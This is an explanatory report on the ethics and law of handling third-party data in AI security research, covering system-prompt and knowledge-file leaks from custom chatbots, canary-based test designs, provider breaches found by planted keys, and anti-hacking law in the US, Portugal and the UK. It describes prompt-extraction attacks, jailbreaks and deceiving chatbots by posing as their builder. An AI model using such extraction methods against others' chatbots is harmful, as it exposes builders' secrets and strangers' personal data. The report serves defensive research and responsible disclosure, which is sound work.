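# Third-Party Data in AI Security Research: What May Be Collected, Kept and Deleted

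## Whose data turns up in AI security tests, and the rules inherited from security research

AI security researchers study how people can make AI systems behave in ways their makers did not intend, and how to prevent it. Much of the work is red teaming, which means attacking a system as an adversary would in order to find its flaws. When the target is a chatbot that the public already uses, a successful attack can give the researcher third-party data, such as a firm's hidden instructions or a stranger's conversation. Third-party data belongs to someone other than the researcher and the company whose product the researcher is testing. The researcher then has to decide how much of it to take, whom to tell and when to destroy it. Security researchers developed norms for those decisions while working on websites, networks and stolen databases, and people who test AI systems largely use the same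 norms.

In a hypothetical case, a recruitment agency sets up a custom GPT, a chatbot that someone outside OpenAI has configured on ChatGPT with their own instructions and files. The agency is the builder, meaning the person or firm that configures a custom chatbot on another company's platform. It writes a system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a chatbot before the user's first message, and an employee pastes the password for the agency's online calendar into it. The agency also uploads a spreadsheet of past candidates as a knowledge file, a document for the chatbot to draw on. A security researcher opens the chatbot, as any member of the public could, and asks about its instructions. The reply contains part of the system prompt, the calendar password and three rows of the spreadsheet.

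OpenAI runs the platform and may have to explain the leak to its customers. The agency has lost control of its instructions and files. The candidates are worse off than either, since they may never have opened the chatbot and cannot know that their phone numbers are now in a researcher's browser. Job seekers who use the chatbot have typed their work histories into it, and a different fault could expose those conversations. A stranger with the calendar password could read the agency's appointments, exposing people who are not in the spreadsheet.

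Who counts as a third party depends on whose product the researcher is testing. If it is ChatGPT, the agency is a third party. If the agency has hired the researcher to test its own chatbot, the system prompt belongs to the agency and the researcher may read it. The candidates are still third parties, and the agency does not have their consent just because it has a spreadsheet of their data.

### What a copy does, and to whom

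A chatbot's system prompt belongs to its builder, as does the rest of its configuration, which lists the files, tools and outside services the chatbot can use. A competitor with a copy can reuse the builder's work, and an attacker can see exactly which restrictions to get around. The harm is commercial and doesn't affect private individuals unless the builder has put a name or a secret into the text.

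Knowledge files vary much more. A restaurant's menu is already public, a price list may be a trade secret, and a textbook may belong to a publisher who never agreed to the upload. A leaked staff list or folder of medical letters exposes the people in it. The leak harms them differently from the builder, so a builder who does not mind it cannot accept it on anyone else's behalf.

Chat logs are the most private material on the list. Platforms normally keep one user's conversations apart from another's, so a tester sees a stranger's chat when that separation fails or when a builder has stored old conversations where the chatbot can read them. Reading the chat is already a harm. In the ethics guidelines for its 2026 security symposium, one of the four leading security conferences, USENIX distinguishes tangible harms, such as financial loss, from violations of a right, which can occur even when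 nobody loses anything tangible. An example in the guidelines of the second kind is studying data that users expect and want to keep private. Removing names from a chat log may not help much, because people describe their own lives in it.

Credentials, meaning passwords and the access keys that let one piece of software into another, do harm when somebody uses them. Unlike the other data discussed here, leaked credentials become worthless once their owner changes them, so a quick report does more good for them than for any other leak. Until then, anyone with a copy can run up charges on the builder's account or reach a second system that holds other people's records. Even trying a password to see whether it works means entering that second system, whose owner has not agreed to the test.

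Memorised training data is text from a model's training set that the model can reproduce word for word. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists privacy leaks among the unsafe behaviours that generative AI systems have already shown. The people at risk are those whose details appeared on pages the developer collected and those who wrote the text. The common defence that the text was already public is fair for a news article, but weaker when a person has since taken the page down, because the text remains in the model and a researcher who publishes the extract puts the details back into circulation.

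Model parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's output. They belong to the model's developer, so they are third-party data only when the product under test runs on another company's model. A copy could let a rival avoid the cost of training, or let an attacker look for weaknesses where the developer cannot watch. The parameters contain private people's details only if those details were in the training text and the model memorised them.

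### The working rules

NextJenSecurity's *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research* (2026), a guide on disclose.io, collects the field's working rules. It has no legal force. It is meant to help honest researchers whom a prosecutor or a company might mistake for criminals, which probably explains why so many of its rules concern conduct that an outsider can check afterwards. Under its rules on other people's data, researchers should take only the minimum, keep it confidential, report the flaw and delete the data.

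The guide lets researchers access or copy only the data they need to investigate, confirm, demonstrate or help fix a flaw. They should alter nothing and, where possible, test away from live systems. Limiting data in this way is called data minimisation, which means collecting only the data a stated purpose requires and keeping it no longer than that purpose requires. Privacy advocates use the term mainly about companies. *Data Minimization*, by the US privacy organisation EPIC, ties the limit to what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" for a product or service that the individual requested. Nobody in the spreadsheet requested a security test, so the limit has to come from the research question. The researcher needs to write that question down before collecting anything, because any amount of data can seem necessary when no purpose has been stated.

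Harley Geiger's proposed amendment to the main US anti-hacking statute, which the guide reprints, treats obtaining, retaining and disclosing information as three separate things for a researcher to minimise. The separation is useful because a researcher can minimise one but not another, for instance by reading a single record and then showing it on a conference slide.

In practice, the minimum is a proof of concept, the smallest demonstration that a flaw is real. One sentence of the agency's system prompt would show that the instructions leak. The candidate rows show that files leak too, but one row would show this as well as three hundred.

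The confidentiality rule allows sensitive data to be disclosed only to the owner of the technology or the owner of the information, except in cases of whistleblowing. Data-protection laws, such as the European Union's GDPR, set further limits.

Security researchers have worked out the rule on reporting more fully than the others. Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and agreeing when to make it public. Under the guide, researchers should report a flaw as soon as is practical after confirming it and include every step needed to reproduce it. They should not hold back details for payment, which could look like extortion. How long to wait before publishing depends on how severe the flaw is, how hard it is to fix, whether the publication can leave out details, what the industry normally does, and whether the owner is willing and able to act. USENIX explains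 that the private report is urgent because an adversary may find the same flaw independently, so a researcher who stays silent leaves people exposed.

The vocabulary for disclosing vulnerabilities is still unsettled. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, examined all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024. Of the 257 that mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities, most used the older phrase "responsible disclosure", although people in industry prefer "coordinated disclosure".

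After disclosure, the researcher deletes any confidential data and documents the deletion. The guide also recommends recording every stage of the research, which conflicts with deletion if the record consists of screenshots. A written log avoids the conflict if it notes what the researcher did, when, and what kind of data appeared, but leaves out the data itself.

Deletion is also the rule on which university practice differs most. Ethics boards are university or company committees that review research for harm to people. Canada's national research ethics policy, quoted in the University of Waterloo's *Guidelines on retention of study information and data*, tells these boards not to automatically require that data be destroyed, because stored information may be useful later. That advice fits data that participants knowingly gave to a study better than it fits a leaked spreadsheet.

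### The Menlo Report

The guide gives instructions but little argument for them. Security researchers usually turn to the Menlo Report for the reasoning. It is modeled on the Belmont Report, which set out principles for research on human subjects in the United States in the 1970s, after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. A working group supported by the US Department of Homeland Security adapted those principles to computing. The department published the text for comment in December 2011, received sixteen comments, and announced its changes a year later in a Federal Register notice, *Response to Comments Received for the "The Menlo Report"* (2012). One change was a plain statement that the report is not official policy. The companion volume, *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Dittrich, Bailey and Kenneally, 2012), addresses corporate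 and independent researchers as well as academics. That matters for chatbots because people can probe them without belonging to any institution.

Three of the report's four principles come from Belmont. *Practical Cybersecurity Ethics* (2023) explains that the fourth covers the wider legal and public interest in cybersecurity.

Respect for Persons means protecting people's ability to decide for themselves, chiefly through informed consent. *Worse Than Spam* (2017), a paper on recruiting software developers for studies, describes informed consent as entering research voluntarily and with adequate information. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) points out that the Menlo Report covers not only the participants who consented but also other people whom work on data and live systems may affect. These include the agency's candidates, who cannot consent in advance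 because the researcher does not know who they are until their records appear. Under the Federal Register notice, researchers may request a waiver of consent where the risk to people is minimal, but they have no authority to grant it themselves.

Beneficence requires researchers to do no harm, and to maximise benefits and minimise harms. The department rejected a standard of zero risk, which in its view would deprive the public of the benefits of research, but it listed personal privacy and the confidentiality of information among the harms that researchers must address. Data minimisation follows almost directly. A test is useful because it proves the flaw, and since one record is enough to do that, each further record puts another person at risk without adding to the proof. A study that measures how many chatbots leak is a harder case because it needs more than one record, and the dispute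 is over what each additional record contributes.

Justice means distributing burdens and benefits fairly. A researcher who tests only small builders, because a large company might take legal action, puts the risk on those least able to respond. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found that only 18 of the 1,154 security papers they reviewed discussed fairness and equity.

*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes Respect for Law and Public Interest as taking reasonable care that a study is legal, being as open about it as possible, and accepting responsibility if something goes wrong. The Menlo Report does not specify which should prevail when law and ethics conflict.

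The principles can also conflict, and in chatbot tests the most likely conflict is between Beneficence and Respect for Persons. Reading five hundred leaked conversations might show how serious a fault is, which would benefit every user of the product, but it would also intrude on five hundred people who thought their conversations were private. The Menlo Report has no formula for resolving this conflict. USENIX requires authors whose analyses reach different conclusions to explain which course they chose and why, and acknowledges that sometimes the most ethical course is not to do the research. It also requires every 2026 submission to include an ethics appendix, by default an analysis of everyone the research may affect. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) puts listing the affected people before reasoning about effects. The order matters for the agency's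 chatbot, because a researcher who starts from effects will think of OpenAI and the agency and may never consider the candidates.

It is unclear how much weight the Menlo Report carries. Sri Ramulu and colleagues call it the de facto reference, but note that the Department of Homeland Security has archived it without a replacement. Only 36 of the papers they reviewed named it, although 251 contained considerations that the team could match to its principles. Another 839 did not discuss ethics, but most of these offered proofs, designs or detection methods and reported no specific flaws. The report also lacks detail. *Knowledge-Base Practicality for Cybersecurity Research Ethics Evaluation* (2020) observes that the report and its companion supply a method but do not commit to concrete practices for particular activities, and *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*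 lists the handling of vulnerability disclosures among the questions the report leaves out. The report is most useful to researchers who have no ethics board to consult, and *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) recommends it to them.

### Where chatbots strain the rules

Neither document was written with chatbots in mind. The NextJenSecurity guide has a passage on AI, but it covers AI as a tool for finding flaws and applies the same principles to that use.

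The rule of minimum access depends on the researcher controlling how much data they access. Testers of ordinary websites often have that control. For example, a tester who suspects that one customer can open another's invoice can create two accounts and try to open one account's invoice from the other. But a chatbot composes its reply from whatever text it has been given, so the tester cannot fix in advance what the reply will contain. The researcher in the invented case asked about instructions and received three people's phone numbers. With chatbots, the rule therefore also has to cover what the researcher does after the reply, which means stopping, not asking for the rest, and not copying the rows into the notes.

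Researchers may also be unable to tell whether the rows a model returns are real, because language models can invent a plausible system prompt or candidate list. The older norms hardly had to deal with this, since a database either returns a stored record or returns nothing. Checking a reply against the genuine data would require the researcher to have data they should not possess. Asking again and getting the same answer is some evidence that the data is real, though a model can repeat an invention. Searching online for one of the names may confirm that a person exists, but it means investigating a stranger. The least intrusive check is to send the data's owner a short fragment and ask whether it matches.

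A researcher who reports invented text as a leak wastes the company's time and may attach a false claim to a real name, while one who assumes the text is invented may handle real data carelessly. It is safer to treat the text as genuine until its owner has ruled that out. Researchers can avoid the problem by planting a canary, a unique fake secret, because they know its exact text in advance and can recognize it if it leaks.

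It is also less obvious than it was whom to tell. Under the guide, the first report goes to the maker or operator of the technology, not to its customer organisations. The recruitment agency is a customer of OpenAI, but it also owns the leaked information, and the guide permits disclosing sensitive data to the owner. Only the agency can change the calendar password, so a researcher who follows the rule about customers strictly leaves that password working while OpenAI considers the report. The rule is better read as covering flaws in the platform, and a leaked credential as justifying telling the builder, here the agency, at once.

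Longpre and colleagues reported that AI testers had not settled these matters and that impressions of basic norms varied widely, including on whether to notify a company before publishing and whether to release the prompts. Their evidence is informal, drawn from conversations among themselves and their colleagues in 2024, but the group included many people who do this work. They also note that red teams in traditional security had authorisation, whereas outsiders who test released AI systems may not. They propose a safe harbour, which is a promise by a company, or a rule of law, that research within set limits will not be punished. They ask for protection against lawsuits and, separately, against account suspension.

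A researcher who loses an account can no longer delete its chat history, and good-faith testers have lost accounts without warning or appeal. Prominent models require an account, as Longpre and colleagues point out, and the tester's conversation normally stays in that account's history. The candidates' phone numbers are therefore in the company's records of the chat as well as in the agency's spreadsheet. There may be further copies in a browser, in the log of a testing script, or with a second AI service if the researcher pasted the reply there for analysis, and deleting a file from a laptop removes none of these.

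## Designing a test that needs no one else's data

The easiest way to keep the candidates' phone numbers out of a browser, a script's log and OpenAI's records is never to receive them. The researcher who questioned the recruitment agency's chatbot could first have built a custom GPT, put a made-up calendar password in its instructions, uploaded a spreadsheet of invented candidates, and asked it the same thing. If it returned the invented rows, the researcher would have shown that custom GPTs can leak their files. OpenAI could act on that report, which would contain no real job applications.

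The first decision in a study is therefore whether the researcher can answer the question with their own accounts, invented secrets, or material that its owner has already made public. A flaw in ChatGPT itself should show up in a chatbot that the researcher owns, because the same software runs it. A mistake by one builder, such as an agency pasting a password into its chatbot's instructions, won't show up there, but the agency can check for it by reading the instructions. An agency that commissions a test can also replace its real spreadsheet with a dummy before the test begins.

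### Playing victim and attacker

In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) asked whether prompts stay confidential when people run a language model on their own computer instead of using a cloud service. The researchers ran four openly available models in environments they controlled and supplied the prompts themselves. Testing real users would have meant reading strangers' prompts from memory and disk.

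Each prompt carried a canary, a random identifier generated for that request. Before sending the prompt, the test program recorded which request held which identifier and checked that the identifier was not already in the place it would later search. Afterwards it searched there for an exact match. Each identifier has 122 random bits, which allows about 5 × 10³⁶ values, so an accidental match is very unlikely.

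The most serious flaw was in llama.cpp, a program that runs models and can serve several clients at once. One logged-in client could load a conversation that another client had saved. The researchers owned both clients, and the attack worked in 200 of 200 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.1% to 100%. When every trial succeeds, the lower end of that interval is n/(n + z²), where n is the number of trials and z is 1.96, which gives 200/203.84 here. Loading a stranger's conversation would have invaded that person's privacy to add one trial, which would barely have changed the interval.

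Ibrahim and colleagues tested a timing leak the same way. A server can save work by reusing its processing of a prompt's opening when another prompt starts with the same text, so an unusually fast reply suggests that somebody recently sent that opening. In the trials, the response times of the fast and slow replies did not overlap, even over a long-distance connection. Testing this on real users would require guessing what they had written, and a correct guess would reveal their text. The researchers could measure the effect with text they already knew.

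To find out how far the problem might reach beyond their own machines, the researchers made a passive count of servers on the public internet on 4 July 2026, collecting only metadata. They found 32,723 servers running Ollama, another program for local models, and 1,221 running llama.cpp, of which 854 exposed complete metadata about the model. The count shows that many people leave these servers open to the internet. It does not show how many of the 1,221 serve several people or run the flawed code, or what those people type. The 98.1% figure is no evidence on these points either, since it describes repetitions of one attack in one set-up. Loading conversations from the public servers would have answered some of these questions, but it would have meant doing to strangers what the study warns about.

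With synthetic prompts, the researchers could also release their test program and supporting material for others to check, which would have been much harder if the material had included private conversations.

### Attacking prompts that are already public

An attack that works on a researcher's own chatbot may fail on other people's, because real builders write odd instructions. Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLEAK*, addressed this by testing in two stages. They developed an automated method for getting a chatbot to repeat its system prompt offline, using simulated chatbots, and then tried it on 50 real ones on Poe, a platform that hosts chatbots made by outsiders.

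Poe lets builders choose whether to hide a chatbot's system prompt. The team counted 7,165 chatbots, of which 3,945 (55%) had hidden prompts, and attacked only chatbots whose prompts were public. Their method reproduced the prompt exactly for 68% of the 50 chatbots they attacked. Queries that earlier researchers had written by hand did so for 20%, and adapted jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model break its rules, did so for 18%.

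The choice spared the builders and made the result easier to trust, because the researchers could compare each reply with the original word by word. They could not have done this with a hidden prompt.

To check whether hidden prompts are harder to extract, the team made their own chatbot, set its prompt to private, and got the same result. This is good evidence that the privacy setting alone does not stop a chatbot from repeating its instructions. It is weaker evidence about the other 3,945 chatbots, because builders who hide a prompt may also be the ones who add instructions against revealing it, and a single chatbot written by the researchers can't show how common that is.

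The sample is also small. By the interval method that Ibrahim and colleagues used, 34 successes in 50 (68%) are compatible with a true rate from about 54% to 79%, assuming the 50 were a random draw from the public chatbots. The rate also comes from 2024 models. These limits don't weaken the team's main finding that an outsider could extract prompts from real products, but they would matter if someone quoted 68% as the share of all Poe chatbots at risk.

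The design does not cover what the hidden prompts contain. Some may hold passwords or customers' names. Public prompts are a poor guide to this, because a builder is less likely to leave a secret in text that anyone can read.

### Planting secrets on other companies' servers

Researchers' own accounts and public prompts are of little use when the suspected leak is inside a company that outsiders cannot inspect. A request to an AI model may pass through several such companies. Aggregators such as OpenRouter forward customers' requests to inference providers, the companies that run the models. Some providers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to routinely store a request after processing it, but customers cannot check this directly.

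From July to November 2026, the industrial security firm Dragos tested what happened along these routes. Its chief research officer, HD Moore, who created the hacking toolkit Metasploit, led the work. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported three provider breaches, theft of prompts, and providers ignoring zero-retention settings.

His team sent nearly two million prompts. According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, each one contained a one-time web address, a fake login, and a real access key to an empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* explains that each secret appeared in only one prompt, so any use of it proved that someone had read that prompt. The researchers could then look up which model and route the prompt had used. They also studied error messages and image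 requests to map roughly 2,000 routes, hundreds of which included a system they could not identify.

The method relies on thieves being unable to tell a planted key from a real one. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) makes the same point about a separate experiment, in which an attacker used a key about ten seconds after it was created.

Of the three kinds of bait, the AWS keys gave the most convincing evidence. Some security scanners try a key they find once, to see whether it works, but they have no reason to keep using it. At the worst-affected provider, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, thieves took a couple of hundred keys, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that they also copied every prompt Dragos sent there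 during a few short windows. At the other two breached providers, some of the stolen prompts carried the zero-retention setting. None of the three providers knew of the breach until Dragos told them.

The fake logins exposed a different problem, which required no break-in. One marketplace for AI services sends each request to the reseller with the lowest price, and a reseller who turns on logging can read and keep the request. People who appeared to be individual sellers on home internet connections tried the fake logins on Dragos's test servers.

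Web addresses are the hardest bait to interpret because software opens links for many reasons. Systems at one Chinese AI company, which Moore later identified to Reuters as MiniMax, fetched the addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those that Dragos had marked as not to be collected or kept. In a statement reported in The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, MiniMax said its security system had stored links from some forwarded requests and opened some of them to check for threats. It said it had kept no full conversations and had found no evidence, in the requests it examined, that anyone outside had received them.

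That explanation is plausible for much of the traffic, and Dragos also recorded large US providers returning to fetch links. A fetched link therefore proves that some system kept it, but not that a person read the prompt. For a request marked zero retention, keeping the link is already a problem. One link appeared weeks later in a channel on Feishu, a workplace chat service, where devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. According to BOL News' *Chinese AI firm MiniMax faces data security concerns*, MiniMax's statement did not address this or the attempts to download private code named in the prompts. Staff investigating a suspicious link might have pasted it there, but a customer's private link would still have reached people the customer never chose.

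Dragos could at least tell where the links leaked. They were opened when providers forwarded the requests to MiniMax's own cloud, but not when other companies ran MiniMax's models independently. This suggests the source was the cloud service rather than the models, and Dragos could make the comparison without seeing any real customer's prompts.

### What a canary leaves unknown

A canary records only that someone used it. A thief who reads a copied prompt but never tries the key leaves no trace, so Dragos's "at least three" is a minimum. It also isn't a rate, and *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* rightly cautions that the study does not show that all AI providers disclose their customers' conversations. A lack of recorded use is especially hard to interpret because use can come late. Someone in China opened one link 24 days after Dragos had sent it, and other links were first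 or last opened months after a single request, so a team that watched for only a week would have missed those visits.

Canaries also can't show whose real data was stolen, even when they show that a route leaks. Network Security Magazine calls it almost certain that the thieves copied real customer traffic processed alongside the planted prompts. That inference is strong for windows in which they took every test prompt, and weaker where they took only some. Even in the strong case, Dragos could not identify any affected customers. The provider might be able to, by checking whose requests it handled in the same windows. OpenRouter said it had notified potentially affected customers. Dragos could not have done this without customer records, which it had designed its test to avoid collecting.

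The evidence was still enough for OpenRouter to remove three providers and withdraw the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the entry points through which providers offer particular models. Some of the withdrawals were precautionary. OpenRouter is also adapting the canary method for its own ongoing checks, which an aggregator can run more easily than an outsider.

### Bait that brings in strangers' data

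A test that starts with invented secrets can still leave real people's data in the researcher's logs. In 2024 the security firm Permiso wanted to know what criminals did with stolen AWS keys. The victims it was helping had not turned on logging for their AI models, so Permiso published a key of its own and turned on full logging. Within minutes, someone was using the key in a service that sold sexual role-play with chatbots, according to Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024). Over two days the firm recorded more than 75,000 successful calls to the models.

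The logs held prompts from the service's customers and the responses to them. The customers presumably had no idea that a security company could read their conversations. Permiso's researchers said that much of the role-play was harmless, while some of it concerned child sexual abuse. The researchers learned something important about why criminals steal these keys, but it is much less clear that they needed to keep every conversation to learn it. A count of calls would have shown the scale, and a small sample would probably have shown the kind of service.

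Security Arsenal describes a similar surprise with a honeypot, a decoy system that researchers set up to attract attackers. This one posed as an AI model server. Scanners found it, and it ended up in directories of supposedly free AI services. An unrelated developer's coding assistant then sent it a real working session, with the conversation history, lists of files and a description of the tools that the assistant could run on the developer's computer. The operator did nothing with the access, but had still received data from someone who was not an attacker.

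Both cases suggest limits that a researcher can build into a test beforehand. A planted key should open an empty account, as Dragos's did, with permissions too narrow to run anything useful. A decoy server can record the time of a request and discard its contents. Even Dragos's restrained test produced some third-party data, since the login attempts came with home internet addresses that could help identify the people behind them. The researchers had to decide what to do with those addresses.

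### The objection that invented data is unrealistic

Synthetic tests can miss what real users store. A researcher who fills a spreadsheet with invented candidates will produce names, phone numbers and tidy columns. A real recruiter may have added a note about someone's illness or uploaded the wrong file. Researchers are unlikely to think of inventing such things, which may account for most of the harm.

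This objection has little force when the aim is only to prove that a flaw exists. If one client can load another's conversation in 200 of 200 trials, the flaw exists whatever the conversation contains. At Dragos's worst-hit provider, the thieves took all the test prompts in their windows, regardless of content.

Bait is a less reliable stand-in for real data when the system under test reacts to content. MiniMax's security software looked for links, so it treated a prompt containing a link differently from how it would treat a prompt about a divorce. Bait can also make a provider look safer than it is. Dragos recommends filters that remove known kinds of password and key from prompts, but Network Security Magazine notes that these won't catch sensitive data that doesn't look like a key. A provider with such a filter could remove every canary and still leak a user's account of a divorce. Researchers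 can reduce the problem by varying the form of the bait and putting it inside realistic requests. They can't remove it entirely, because they can detect a leak from someone else's server only when somebody uses the bait.

The objection is correct when the question is how much or how many. IT Pro's *Researchers warn thousands of active AWS access keys are publicly exposed* (2026) reports that Truffle Security, a firm that searches for leaked passwords and keys, found 64,024 distinct AWS key pairs in public code, datasets and similar places between August 2022 and August 2026. The firm retested 10,616 for which it had complete credentials, and 88% of those still worked, including 526 root keys, which give full control of an account. Half of the live keys with a known creation date were more than five years old. Planted keys could not have revealed this, because the finding is about thousands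 of owners leaving their exposed keys active.

Truffle Security could learn whether a stranger's key worked only by trying it, a step that a canary study avoids. Amazon issues the keys and could in principle have answered the same question from its own records. It had already flagged and restricted 929 of the 7,590 active users in Truffle Security's data. But it might not have published the total, and outside researchers often do this kind of work because companies don't.

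Some questions about how common a mistake is, or how much harm a leak would do, still require real data. Studies that downloaded real builders' files to measure leaks across many custom chatbots relied on that argument. The argument is worth checking for each study, because counting the chatbots that leak files may only require a yes or no for each one.

### Choosing a design

A researcher can make the choice in this order, stopping at the first step that answers the question.

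1. Write the question in one sentence, and say whether it concerns the platform's software, one builder's product, or what people have stored. If the sentence covers more than one, split it.
2. For the platform's software, reproduce the flaw on accounts or machines you own, with invented secrets and a canary in each test. Play both the victim and the attacker.
3. If the result has to hold for products that other people built, test ones whose owners have published the relevant content. Then build a private one yourself and see whether the result changes.
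4. If the leak may be inside a company you cannot inspect, plant a different canary in every request. Make sure it opens nothing of value, record as little as possible about whoever uses it, and decide in advance how long to watch.
5. If the question is about what people have stored, ask the company or builder that already holds the data to count it for you, or look for volunteers who will supply their own.
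6. If none of this works, write down why each step failed and the smallest number of real records that would answer the question. Collect nothing until you have checked whether you have permission.

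## Checking what the law, the company and the ethics board allow

If a researcher can't answer the question with invented secrets, public prompts or volunteers, they have to find out who could permit the collection of real records. No single approval covers everything, because the law, the company and the ethics board each control different things. Anti-hacking law determines whether the state may punish the researcher for accessing the data, and data-protection law limits what the researcher may then do with details about people. The company that runs the product decides whether to sue or to close the researcher's account. A university's ethics board decides whether staff and students may do the research in the university's name.

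### Anti-hacking law in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, punishes people who obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding the authorisation they have. Reading information counts as obtaining it, so a tester can fall under the Act without saving a file.

It is unclear how this applies to a chatbot that anyone may talk to. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorisation when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. The researcher who asked the recruitment agency's chatbot about its instructions did not enter anything in the ordinary sense, because the chatbot sent the text in reply to a question. But a company could argue that the hidden prompt was off limits and that the researcher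 got in by asking the question. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, relied partly on the Act in 2025 when it sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, over attempts to extract its system prompt. A security researcher would be a much more sympathetic defendant than a competitor, but the Act's basic access offence doesn't require a bad motive.

Under a charging policy the Justice Department issued in May 2022, motive affects whether federal prosecutors should bring a case. They should decline if the evidence shows that the person did, and intended to do, good-faith security research. To meet the policy's definition, the person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and use the resulting information primarily to make that kind of product, or its users, safer.

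The definition doesn't limit how much data a researcher may copy or set a deadline for deleting it. The amount matters only as evidence about harm. A researcher who stopped at the agency's three rows could easily show that they tried to avoid harming the candidates, but one who asked for the rest of the spreadsheet would struggle to. Posting the rows online would also cast doubt on whether the researcher met the third part of the definition.

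Under the policy, prosecutors also should not treat breaking a website's terms of service as a crime in itself, so using a jailbreak that the terms forbid is not enough on its own for a case against a chatbot tester.

The policy binds only federal prosecutors. Defendants cannot enforce it in court, and the department can change it without asking Congress. State prosecutors have their own statutes, and a company that can show enough loss may sue under the federal Act whatever the department thinks of the researcher's motives.

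### Portugal's exemption and its conditions

Portugal's Decree-Law 125/2025, which implements the European Union's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, also adds Article 8-A to the country's cybercrime law. The article creates an exemption that can protect security testers even if nobody authorised the test. The government published the decree-law on 4 December 2025, with effect from 3 April 2026, according to CIBERIA's *New Cybersecurity Law in Portugal*.

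Woolslayer (2025), in *A Safer Future for Security Research*, sets out most of the conditions, and the article adds a few more. To escape punishment, a researcher must:

- act only to find vulnerabilities, which the researcher must not have created;
- seek no improper financial gain, although ordinary pay for the work is allowed;
- use proportionate methods, and not disrupt systems, damage or alter data, copy data unnecessarily or cause other harm;
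- avoid denial-of-service attacks, social engineering, phishing, credential theft and malware;
- report the flaw immediately to the system's owner, to whoever holds the data and to the national cybersecurity authority;
- comply with data-protection law and keep the data confidential;
- delete any data obtained within ten days of the flaw being fixed.

The Portuguese article is far more specific about third-party data than the US policy. It also settles whether to tell the recruitment agency or only OpenAI, which was awkward under the older norms. OpenAI runs the system and the agency holds the candidates' data, so a researcher relying on the article would report to both, and to the Portuguese authority. Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution* also lists immediate disclosure to the authority among the strict rules, so the researcher can't wait for the company's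 response before telling the authority.

Two of the conditions are difficult to apply to chatbots. Legislators presumably banned social engineering to protect people from being deceived, but testers often deceive chatbots in much the same way, for instance by claiming to be the chatbot's builder. A prosecutor could argue that the ban covers this. The more natural reading is that it doesn't, since no person has been tricked, but a researcher would be relying on a reading that the courts have had little time to test. It is similarly unclear how the ban on credential theft applies to the calendar password. Receiving it doesn't look like theft, since the researcher never asked for it, but logging in with it would be much harder to defend.

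The data-protection condition may matter most. A tester who keeps candidates' details without a legal basis risks a fine under data-protection law and could also lose the exemption from punishment for hacking.

Woolslayer's enthusiasm is unsurprising, since he is policy counsel at HackerOne, which runs vulnerability-reporting programmes for other firms and campaigns for laws like this one. Even he calls the article a foundation that still needs clear guidance. It protects against punishment in Portugal, but prosecutors elsewhere can ignore it, and a single chatbot test can easily involve a researcher in one country, a builder in another and servers in a third.

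### The United Kingdom's unfinished reform

In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence, with no defence for well-meaning researchers. Police once came to the door of the Belfast security consultant Simon Whittaker after wrongly connecting his research with the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack. He described this in an interview recalled in Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*, and said reform would let researchers look at problems in more detail without worrying about breaking the law.

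Security Minister Dan Jarvis promised a statutory defence in December 2025. In February 2026 a parliamentary committee debated amendments on the subject. One, reported in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18*, would have made the government review within twelve months whether the Act was holding back cybersecurity. Liberal Democrat MP Freddie Van Mierlo supported it, arguing that businesses underestimate their risks partly because the Act stops professionals from finding them. In May the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, placed reform of the Act in a National Security Bill. The government had not yet published a draft and expected to introduce the bill later in the year, according to The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul*.

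A week later, people briefed by officials described a much narrower defence than campaigners wanted. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported that it would cover only scanning internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to be British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council and do the tests themselves. They would also have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, before confirming that it was real. Around 300 people hold the accreditation, about 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 who work in the sector.

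The requirement to stop is the strictest form of data minimisation that any of these governments has considered, and it would protect the people in the agency's spreadsheet very well. But it could leave researchers without the proof that system owners often need before they act. The problem is worse for chatbots, because a researcher who had to stop at the first suspicious reply could not ask again to see whether the model had invented it. The restriction to scanning would probably exclude this test anyway, because it involves a conversation with someone else's chatbot. The restriction would seem to allow counting servers that run language models, as Ibrahim and colleagues did.

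Officials are reportedly worried that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. Industry groups reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive rules and have reported no difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals. This is some evidence against the government's fear, although the groups have an interest in the outcome. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, objects to the accreditation rule because it would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The rule would also exclude independent researchers, who do a large share of the work on public chatbots.

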